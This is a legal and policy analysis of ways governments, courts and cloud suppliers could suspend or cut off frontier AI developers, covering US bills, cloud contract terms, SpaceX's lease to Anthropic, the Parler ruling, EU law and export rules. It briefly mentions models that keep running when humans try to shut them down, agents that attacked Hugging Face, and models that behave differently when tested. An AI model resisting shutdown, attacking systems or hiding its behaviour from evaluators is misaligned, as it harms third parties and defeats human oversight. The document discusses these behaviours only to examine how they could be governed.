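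The summary defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Models already on sale arguably meet that definition, in which case the ban would remove them from the market. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists more specific criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. If meeting one of these criteria is enough, the bill could cover current models, since they already help with AI research.

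The pause has no fixed end. A president could prolong it by not staffing the new agency, or Congress by not funding it. The law would not require an official finding, so a developer would have none to challenge in court and would have to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional.

Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Irreplaceable, the advocacy group linked to one of the San Francisco plaintiffs, began campaigning in early December to halt all frontier development.

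### Why a construction ban leaves models running

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* quotes its ban on "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". The ban would not require an official to find that any model was dangerous, and it would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation and expressly lifted it.

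The bill would not switch off chips that are already installed, and a finished model needs no others to run. It also would not stop a developer from training a new model in an existing data centre. Developers could also make their software more efficient or rent capacity abroad.

The ban would work slowly, by limiting growth. Anthropic, for example, has signed large leases that have not yet begun, and would lose much of the capacity it expected from them if the buildings were never finished. The next generations of models might then arrive later or be smaller. The more than 40 local ballot measures restricting data centres that voters approved in November would also limit growth slowly, but a developer can avoid a local ban by building elsewhere. To take a dangerous model out of service, a government would need a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

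### The main objections

Critics can fairly call the triggers vague. The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" as present or impending, which adds little, and the danger it describes is itself a risk of harm. To apply it to the Hugging Face attack, which came nowhere near 50 deaths, the secretary would probably have had to argue that the same agents could have done much worse elsewhere. However, an order would have to describe the dangerous conduct and state what would end the suspension, whereas Lutnick's June letters gave Anthropic no criteria for when the restrictions might return. Judges could also clarify the terms over time, if orders lasted long enough to reach them.

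Evaluators might also be too slow. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first licence to hire a verifier, so the first report might come well over a year and a half after the bill became law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom colleague, concedes that the science of measuring AI is "nowhere near" what serious oversight needs. The secretary could use the emergency power without waiting for verifiers, by issuing a provisional order without a technical assessment, but that order would rest on little evidence. Amodei's fixed 60-day wait would give evaluators some time, though it may not be enough for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

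David Sacks, the Trump adviser, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds partly address this objection by placing the most expensive duties only on the largest developers. Amodei's proposed wait would mainly slow the leaders if "much stronger" meant stronger than any existing model, but it would also slow a challenger trying to catch up if the phrase meant stronger than the company's own last model.

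Officials can abuse a blocking power too. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how a security power can be used against a company that has criticised the government. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary overrule the department's AI security chief. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Written findings, hearings and notice to Congress would make abuse easier to detect, but mostly after the model had gone offline.

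The objection about China carries more weight against a moratorium than against a suspension. A 45-day order against one model would reduce the United States' lead only slightly, while an open-ended pause would give foreign developers until Congress finished its work to catch up. Sanders and Casar want the government to pursue international agreements and export controls so that other countries stop as well. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as favouring a slowdown or pause if other countries joined. Neither bill makes the American halt conditional on an international agreement, so American developers would stop first.

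## What compute contracts allow suppliers to do

A compute provider can stop serving an AI developer without any of the powers in these bills. Its contract may already allow this, and if not, it can break the contract and pay damages. The standard terms that small developers accept give suppliers a lot of freedom to stop service. The largest developers negotiate contracts that seem to give suppliers much less, though Anthropic's lease from SpaceX is a big exception.

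### Standard cloud terms

Most customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, accept its standard Customer Agreement, which AWS last updated on 1 June 2026. AWS can suspend some or all of a customer's services immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that any of these is true:

- The use by the customer, or by the customer's own users, poses a security risk to AWS or to anyone else.
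- The use could harm AWS's systems, or another customer's systems or data.
- The use could expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability.
- The use could be fraudulent.
- The customer or one of its users has materially breached the agreement.
- The customer has failed to pay.
- The customer has stopped operating normally or entered bankruptcy, though bankruptcy law limits how far a supplier can rely on this.

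If a developer's agents attacked another company from AWS machines, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AWS could suspend the developer's service the same day on the security ground. The liability ground is even broader, because AWS only has to reasonably determine that the use "could" expose someone to liability. Most frontier developers are already defending lawsuits over their models. By contrast, a plaintiff seeking an injunction from a federal judge must show that harm is likely.

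AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, but it promises at least 12 months' notice before withdrawing a major feature that customers generally use. Either side can terminate if the other commits a material breach and does not fix it within 30 days of being notified.

AWS can terminate a customer's contract immediately if the problem behind a suspension cannot be fixed or has lasted 30 days, or if AWS loses technology it gets from another company. It can also do so to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". An official with no power to halt a model could therefore ask AWS to drop the developer, and AWS could agree without breaching its contract. The Constitution sets some limit on such requests, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into punishing someone for speech.

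A developer that loses its account may also lose what it stored there. After an ordinary termination on 30 days' notice, AWS leaves the customer's content in place for another 30 days and lets a customer that has paid its bills retrieve it. AWS does not promise this when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. In those cases, a developer that kept the only copy of a model's weights on AWS would have no contractual right to get them back.

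AWS's customer agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. It also excludes lost profits, revenue and customers, and losses from the service being unavailable. A start-up that paid AWS $10 million for the affected services over that period could recover at most $10 million, and nothing for the sales it lost while its chatbot was offline.

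The other two large clouds have had broadly similar standard terms. Google has usually given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before suspending them, but it can suspend them immediately if their use threatens its network or other customers. It can also terminate on 30 days' notice. Microsoft's customer agreement has allowed termination without cause on 60 days' notice, but subscriptions already bought continue to the end of their term. Both companies have generally capped their liability at about a year's fees.

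### Why a large developer's contract differs

A developer that commits tens of billions of dollars can refuse terms like these. AWS can change its standard agreement by posting a new version on its website, which would be a poor basis for a ten-year commitment. The supplier also wants certainty, because it may be constructing buildings and buying chips for one customer.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that its compute contracts firmly bind both sides. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the filing as amended in early November commits Anthropic to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum of about $276 billion in total. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. CNA quotes an earlier draft of the filing in which the Microsoft commitment is non-cancelable "except in the event of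 Microsoft's uncured material breach".

Investors can learn from these terms mainly when Anthropic may stop paying, but not when Google, Amazon or Microsoft may stop supplying it. A customer that has to pay for years is unlikely to let its supplier leave on 30 days' notice, so the suppliers' rights are probably narrow too, though this is an inference. The leases for Google's chips through Broadcom are clearer, because neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults.

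Negotiated contracts probably still allow suspension for security threats, unlawful use and non-payment. A cloud company would be reckless to promise to keep running an agent that is attacking its other customers. The developer's lawyers would try to limit suspension to the affected workload, require advance notice where possible, and require service to be restored quickly.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, told investors in its 2025 prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from contracts under which customers pay whether or not they use the capacity. CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against such contracts, and lenders normally restrict a borrower from giving up the income that secures their loans. A supplier like this may therefore need its lenders' consent to drop a large customer. In September 2025 Nebius, another AI cloud company, disclosed that its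 contract with Microsoft protects Microsoft, the customer, by letting it terminate part of the deal if Nebius delivers chips late and has no alternative to offer.

A supplier can also fail to deliver without deciding to cut anyone off. According to Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter analysis *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Anthropic's amended filing lists about $213.8 billion of commitments that either carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier's financing. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a data centre lease. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing.

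### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), either side could end Anthropic's compute agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Anthropic had announced the deal on 6 May 2026 without giving these terms, two weeks before SpaceX published its prospectus.

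Musk then wrote on X that the commitment was shorter. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* quotes him as calling it a 180-day lease, after which either party could cancel on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and would provide a "reasonable off-ramp", but might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight".

The two companies have since changed the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the successive filings:

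| Date (2026) | Document or statement | Payment | When either side may give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | No waiting period stated |
| 28 May | Musk's post on X | Not stated | After 180 days |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | After the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | After periods ending in January 2027 and March 2027, under separate agreements |

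Musk was probably describing the June terms loosely, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. Taken literally, his version would have committed SpaceX for at least nine months.

The figures in the prospectuses are documented terms, and a company that misstates an important contract to investors can be liable under securities law. The October version replaces the earlier ones. The $120.5 billion is a maximum, which Anthropic will reach only if neither side ends the contract early.

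In a post on X in May, Musk claimed that SpaceX can take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, points out that this term was not in the official announcement and that it is unclear whether it is in the contract. If it is not, the post does not give SpaceX that right, because one side cannot add a term to a signed contract by announcing it.

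Willison (2026) presumes in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm to humanity. In practice he would on the day SpaceX switched off the chips, but if Anthropic sued, a judge would decide whether the harm condition had been met, unless the contract left that decision to SpaceX.

A harm clause would matter most before the fixed periods end, when SpaceX has no general right to leave. From January 2027 SpaceX can give notice under one agreement without giving a reason, and from March under both. A harm clause would then only let it act in less than 90 days.

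SpaceX seems to use the same exit terms with other customers. Google has agreed to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it* reports that Google's contract has similar exit terms, as does one with Reflection AI, a smaller developer. According to SpaceX's third-quarter report, its cloud contracts typically last three years, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

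### What Anthropic would have to replace

Anthropic's filing gives only the months in which the fixed periods end, so the exact exit dates are uncertain. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the chips under one agreement between about 1 April and 1 May 2027, and those under the other between about 30 May and 29 June. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) uses the later dates.

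By then SpaceX would be supplying about $3.1 billion of compute a month. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month. Other suppliers are also adding capacity, so SpaceX's share of the total will be smaller than $3.1 billion out of $3.3 billion.

The number of chips is harder to estimate. In June, $1.25 billion a month paid for about 325,000 Nvidia chips. At the same price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000, but the price may have risen and the chips may be newer models. Anthropic reports only a combined monthly total for the two agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would lose in the spring and how much in the summer.

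The nearest substitutes would be Nvidia chips from Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, because Anthropic could move work to them without adapting it to another kind of chip. But much of the new capacity may come too late, since SpaceX could stop supplying compute by the end of June. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments by the end of September 2027.

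Building new data centres would take even longer. Musk says that SpaceX can bring one online in eight or nine months and that competitors need about two and a half years. The comparison favours his own company, but even SpaceX's figure is about three times the notice period. Anthropic normally buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so after a notice it would probably have to pay high short-term prices, limit customers' use or postpone training.

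A 90-day notice period is long enough to protect a training run that is already well advanced. Engineers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, which they can move to another cluster of similar chips. The notice would therefore mostly affect the next run, though an immediate suspension on security grounds could stop the current one.

SpaceX has good reasons not to give notice. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily redeploy the chips to others because compute was scarce, but it might still struggle to find new tenants for that much capacity.

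The clause may be more useful as a way to raise the price. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, argued in November that SpaceX could threaten to leave and then offer the same chips at two or three times the price. Musk replied that this "works both ways", since Anthropic could leave if compute became cheap. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting and probably wanted another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic had not announced such an order.

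### What a wrongful cut-off costs the supplier

A supplier that stops service without the right to do so has to pay damages, which are meant to put the customer where it would have been if the supplier had performed. For a developer, the most obvious loss is the extra cost of replacement compute. It could also claim lost profits if the supplier could have foreseen them, unless the contract excludes them.

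A right to end the contract on notice sharply reduces the damages a supplier owes, because courts generally award them only up to the date when the supplier could lawfully have ended the contract. If SpaceX switched off all the chips without notice after both fixed periods had ended, and replacements cost 50% more than SpaceX's $3.1 billion a month, the extra cost over the three-month notice period would be about $4.7 billion. A supplier without such a right that left a long contract early could owe the extra cost for years.

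Courts usually enforce caps on liability even when a breach is deliberate. In 1994 New York's highest court ruled on a contract whose caps did not apply to "willful acts". A software company had abandoned the work because it was losing money, and the court held that the caps still protected it because acting out of financial self-interest was not wilful in the sense the contract meant. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that companies cannot limit their liability for wilful injury but can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A cloud company that dropped a small developer for a better-paying customer could therefore work out in advance the most it would owe.

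### Why judges seldom order a supplier to continue

A developer whose service has stopped would rather regain access to its chips than win damages two years later. But judges rarely order a company to perform a contract if money would be an adequate remedy. They are also reluctant to supervise work that needs constant cooperation, such as running a data centre, which requires staff, electricity, repairs and software updates. In 2021 a judge refused to order AWS to restore service to the social network Parler, partly because of the contract.

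Scarcity can lead a court to order a supplier to keep supplying. In 1975 a federal appeals court ordered Amoco to resume supplying propane to Laclede Gas, a Missouri utility, under a long-term contract, because Laclede probably could not find another supplier willing to commit for so long. A developer could make the same argument about a large block of chips, but Laclede's case concerned goods, while compute is usually a service, and Amoco had no right to cancel whenever it liked. The argument would be much weaker against SpaceX, since a judge would be ordering it to continue for 90 days at most.

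A cap on damages may help a developer persuade an English court to keep its compute contract in force during a dispute. In 2014 the Court of Appeal considered a case between a company that ran an online marketplace and the firm that had licensed the platform to it. The contract excluded lost profits and capped other damages. The judges held that a court could consider these limits when deciding whether money was an adequate remedy, and could keep the contract in force until the dispute was over. American judges are often less sympathetic, reasoning that a company is bound by a cap it accepted in a negotiated contract.

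### How far good faith limits a supplier

Most American states read a duty of good faith into every contract, which prevents a party from using its discretion to deprive the other of what it bargained for. Washington state law governs AWS's standard agreement with American customers. Washington's Supreme Court has held that a party does not act in bad faith simply by enforcing its rights under the contract, but that the duty does apply when a contract gives one party discretion over a decision.

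The developer would have little to complain about if AWS gave 30 days' notice of termination, because the agreement allows termination for any reason. But if AWS suspended the developer over a security risk that AWS had invented, the developer could rely on both the duty of good faith and the requirement that AWS decide reasonably.

Texas, where SpaceX is based, does not imply a general duty of good faith in commercial contracts. The companies have not said which state's law governs their lease. Even in a state that does imply the duty, Anthropic would struggle to show that SpaceX could not use a termination right that both prospectuses say either side has. SpaceX could probably also lawfully threaten to end the lease unless Anthropic paid more, since it would be free to leave and to propose new terms.

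### European limits on termination

No American federal statute gives cloud customers a minimum notice period. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closer. Under the act, a business cannot enforce an unfair term that it imposed on another business that had tried to negotiate. A term is presumed unfair if it allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. Deciding whether notice is unreasonably short involves considering whether the customer could switch to a comparable service and how much it would lose.

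That could help a small European developer that gets 30 days to replace scarce chips. But the rule on unfair terms covers only access to and use of data, and liability and termination where data-related obligations are involved. A clause that let a cloud company withhold a customer's weights fits that description well, but one that only ended the rental of chips fits less easily, and the company would argue that the rule doesn't cover it. A large developer that had negotiated its own contract could not use the rule for any terms it had been able to influence.

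The Data Act also gives customers a right to switch providers. The provider can require no more than two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days, though the provider can extend it to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible. The old provider must keep the service running during the move, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching. A developer that had received a termination notice might try to keep its chips for longer by asking to switch, but the Act does not clearly cover that situation. Only customers in the EU have this right, so a San Francisco developer renting chips in Memphis could not use it.

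France has an older and broader rule. Under its Commercial Code, a company that ends an established business relationship, even in part, is liable if it did not give enough written notice for the circumstances, especially the length of the relationship. The rule can apply even if the supplier followed the notice period in the contract. A supplier that gives 18 months' notice is not liable under this rule. A supplier can also leave without notice if the customer has seriously breached the contract. Damages usually cover the profit the customer lost during the months of notice it should have received but did not. A judge can also order interim measures, which may include making the supplier continue the relationship for a time.

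A French developer such as Mistral could rely on this rule against a cloud company that had served it for several years. A developer with a one-year relationship would probably be entitled to only a few months' notice. French courts have disagreed about whether the rule overrides a contract that chooses foreign law, as American cloud companies' contracts often do.

The EU's notice rules for online platforms do not cover renting out chips. A 2019 regulation requires platforms to give a business 30 days' notice before ending its account, with exceptions such as a legal duty to act sooner. It covers services that connect businesses with consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores, so it could apply if an app store removed a developer's chatbot. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal the regulation.

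The Digital Services Act covers cloud companies because they host other people's data. A host that suspends a customer in the EU over content that is illegal or breaks the host's terms must tell the customer why. The Act does not require advance notice or continued service, so a cloud company could switch off a developer's account and send the explanation at the same time.

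## Cut-offs that have happened, and orders that bind suppliers

Cloud companies have cut off large customers several times, but judges have seldom ruled on whether they had the right to. The main American ruling is *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*, a 2021 case about a social network that used AWS under its standard terms.

### How Parler lost its host

Parler presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed few posts. It signed up with AWS in June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021. AWS says it complained repeatedly about posts encouraging violence. After supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January and Twitter banned him, many new users joined Parler. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

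On 9 January 2021 AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day, saying that Parler could not comply with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler went offline that night. On 11 January it sued and asked the US District Court for the Western District of Washington to make AWS restore service. Judge Barbara Rothstein heard the request on 14 January and refused it a week later in her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

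Parler also claimed that AWS had violated competition law by conspiring with Twitter, but the judge saw no evidence of a conspiracy. Parler's best argument was about its contract with AWS.

### Two clauses read together

The agreement let either side terminate if the other committed a material breach and did not fix it within 30 days of being told. AWS had given Parler little more than a day, so Parler argued that AWS had broken the contract.

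Judge Rothstein pointed to the next line of the same clause, which let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had a right to suspend the customer under section 6. Section 6 let AWS suspend a customer immediately if it determined that the customer was in breach, so once Parler was in breach, AWS could suspend or terminate without waiting. AWS maintained that it had only suspended the account, but the judge thought the distinction did not matter at that stage because AWS could do either in the same circumstances.

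On this reading, the 30 days protect AWS but hardly ever protect its customers. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* (2021), a commentary by two lawyers, calls this part of the ruling unfair but accepts that AWS could suspend Parler at once. AWS's current terms are slightly better for customers, because a right to suspend no longer always gives AWS a right to terminate at once, but suspension still makes a chatbot as unavailable as termination would.

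### Why the threat of extinction counted for little

Parler told Judge Rothstein that it could not function online without AWS and faced "extinction". That is normally a strong argument, because the Ninth Circuit treats the threat of being driven out of business as irreparable harm. Rothstein accepted that Parler's injuries might be irreparable, but the Supreme Court's *Winter* test requires irreparable harm to be likely, and AWS disputed that it was. Parler also weakened its case by admitting that money could compensate for much of the harm.

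She made no finding on whether Parler would go out of business, and it didn't at the time. PYMNTS's *Parler drops antitrust suit against Amazon* reports that Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller host, SkySilk, after at least six large providers had reportedly turned it down. It had been offline for about five weeks.

The judge also left Parler's underlying claims open, and she did not mention AWS's defence under Section 230, the statute that protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post. Parler dropped the case on 2 March, so she never made a final ruling on those claims. According to MyNorthwest, Parler then sued in a state court for breach of contract, unfair trade practices and defamation, seeking damages instead of the return of its hosting.

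### What Parler's case means for an AI developer

Parler never denied that its users' posts broke AWS's rules, which made the contract claim easy to decide. If a developer disputed the breach, the judge would have to look at the evidence, and the developer might at least raise the "serious questions" that the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale requires. If the supplier had invented the breach, the developer would have a good case.

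A negotiated contract may also lack the kind of suspension clause that AWS relied on. But the judge read the clauses as written, so a developer that negotiates a long cure period and leaves in a broad suspension clause could lose as Parler did.

Judge Rothstein gave a lot of weight to public safety. Ruling two weeks after the riot, she thought that restoring Parler would bring back the violent posts that had led AWS to act. A cloud company could use the same argument if it cut off a developer because the developer's agents were breaking into other companies' servers, but not if it wanted the chips for a customer who would pay more.

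The extinction argument suits small developers best. A start-up with a single cloud account can truthfully tell a judge that a cut-off may put it out of business, but it has probably accepted standard terms that allow the cut-off. Anthropic has stronger contracts, but it has so many suppliers that it would struggle to show that losing one threatened its survival. It would probably have to rely on a narrower loss, such as a ruined training run or customers who leave for good, and on the scarcity of chips.

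The Parler ruling also came from only one trial judge, early in the case, before either side had to hand over evidence. Another judge could read a similar contract differently.

### Microsoft's two cut-offs in 2025

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13%, reportedly to comply with sanctions the European Union had imposed on Nayara on 18 July. *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (The Week, 2025) reports Nayara's objection that Microsoft relied on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Nayara also argued that EU measures had no force in India, and that Microsoft had locked it out of its own data although it had paid for its licences in full.

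Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for urgent interim relief under India's arbitration statute, and the judge issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services, and the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return if the problem recurred, according to Bar and Bench's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (2025). Nayara later said that the court had decided in its favour, as WorldECR (2025) reports, but Bar and Bench's account contains no ruling on whether the suspension was lawful. The lawsuit may well have led Microsoft to restore the services sooner, but it does not show what an Indian judge would have ordered if Microsoft had refused.

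Two months later Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's service and did not restore it. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that an Israeli unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

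Smith wrote that Microsoft never opened the customer's files. Its reviewers used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and figures for the unit's storage in the Netherlands, and he acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not see. A cloud company investigating a developer could likewise see from its records that the customer was using a great many chips, but it might need a whistleblower or a journalist to learn what the chips were being used for.

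The cut-off may not have achieved much. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the country within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS instead (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*). No court appears to have reviewed Microsoft's decision.

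### A suspension by mistake

Suppliers can also cut off a customer by mistake. On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud's automated systems suspended Railway, a company that hosts software for over three million users and reportedly spends more than $10 million a year with Google. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) explains that Google had been suspending accounts widely after a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining. Google lifted the suspension after nine minutes, but Railway needed about eight hours to recover.

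Railway's work on other clouds and in its own rented space also failed, because the system that directed its traffic ran only on Google. Anthropic manages several suppliers' chips as a single pool, which normally protects it from the loss of one supplier. If the software that assigns the work depended on one supplier, a short suspension by that supplier could interrupt everything. Anthropic has not said publicly how it guards against this.

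### Has a supplier ever cut off an AI developer?

There is no well-documented case of a compute provider voluntarily cutting off an AI developer. Small developers may have lost accounts without news coverage, and larger companies may have settled such disputes privately, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence of how often it happens. Even Amazon, whose warning about a jailbreak led to the June export order, kept supplying Anthropic with chips.

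The closest case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips to customers including Chinese companies. The United States suspects it of diverting chips to China. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings after American officials began investigating. In November the US put Megaspeed and its units on a trade blacklist, and another landlord, DayOne, told its lenders it would end its contracts with a Megaspeed unit within 90 days. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) quotes people who said the unit had rented 18 megawatts of capacity.

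The blacklist restricts sales of American technology to Megaspeed but did not directly order landlords to evict the company. DayOne, however, wanted to sell shares in the United States and needed to satisfy its investors first. An American developer in serious trouble with the government might face similar pressure, because its suppliers also depend on lenders, and several of them want government contracts. But Megaspeed is itself a compute provider, so its removal stopped developers only indirectly.

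### When a court order binds a supplier

Under Rule 65, a federal injunction also binds anyone "in active concert or participation" with the defendant who has actual notice of it. A judge who orders a developer to stop therefore does not need to issue a separate order against its cloud company. The plaintiff can give the company notice by sending it a copy of the injunction.

A court order against a customer can bind a supplier that continues to provide a routine service. In 2015 record companies won an order against people who had revived Grooveshark, a music site that had closed over copyright infringement. Cloudflare, a network company, kept directing visitors to the new site and argued that its service was passive and automatic. A federal judge in New York held that Cloudflare was helping the site's operators break the order and had to stop, even if the operators could have found another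 provider.

An order against a customer might not bind a supplier that merely does nothing. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Chicago considered the case of a family that had won an order against people who defamed them on a consumer complaints website. The people ignored the order, so the family sought to enforce it against the website. The judges refused because the website's operator had merely left the posts up.

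A compute provider looks more like Cloudflare, since a training run needs its chips and electricity continuously. But the provider has to know which job is forbidden. If an order named one model, the provider would have to guess which job to stop unless the developer told it where the model was running. A cautious provider might then close the developer's whole account. To avoid that, a judge would have to describe the forbidden work in terms the provider could check.

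Judges can also use the All Writs Act, a statute from 1789. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers that gambling suspects dialled, although the company had done nothing wrong. A judge might similarly require a cloud company to hand over usage records or help shut down a workload. But the burden on the company must be reasonable, and in 2016 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to use the Act to make Apple unlock a suspect's iPhone.

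All of this depends on an underlying order against the developer, which the San Francisco nonprofits have not obtained. If they did, Google would have notice of it, since it is both a defendant in that case and one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. A California judge would apply the state's own similar rule on who is bound.

### Export rules that reach hosting

Governments can also regulate the supplier directly. In November 2026 the US did this with a rule targeting remote access to GPUs by Chinese developers, which could not buy Nvidia's best chips and had been renting them in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

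A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres are counted together. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so splitting one into pieces small enough to avoid the rule would be very difficult.

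The rule applies to chips already installed abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese developer above the threshold, its owner needs a licence from BIS, the export-control agency, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers computing used to train models for Chinese developers, so they can't easily avoid it by having a foreign firm do the training.

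Unlike the June order against Anthropic, which stopped two finished models, this rule can stop a developer from training at all, and no official has to find that the model would be dangerous. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access" (Hindustan Times, *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). Bankers began reconsidering loans to a Singapore cloud company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad.

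Suppliers have reportedly gone further than the rule requires. Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms* cites a CNBC report that chip sellers told specialised cloud companies they could lose access to Nvidia's chips if they rented even part of their capacity to Chinese firms. A licence requirement with a threshold may therefore work as a ban in practice.

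Some developers have other options. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, which American suppliers don't control. Chinese companies are also exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China, though people in the industry think this is risky.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside export control, and it treated remote use of software in much the same way before the Fable order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The Senate has not passed that bill. BIS's announcement (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security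 Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

BIS has one better argument than it had in June. It can say that it is controlling the use of American chips, which are plainly subject to export law, whereas the order against Anthropic had to treat a customer's question to a model as an export. The weakest part may be the licence for data centres already serving Chinese customers, because BIS did not identify which existing prohibition that licence would lift.

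None of this lets BIS cut off an American developer's access to chips in the United States. The rule depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and on the chips being abroad. Economic sanctions also generally need a foreign target, though they can cover hosting. In 2024, for example, the US Treasury barred American companies from supplying certain cloud-based business software to anyone in Russia.

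### British orders against suppliers

Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court for two kinds of order when an online service will not comply. One requires companies that support the service, such as payment and advertising firms, to withdraw their support. The other requires companies that control access, such as internet providers and app stores, to block it.

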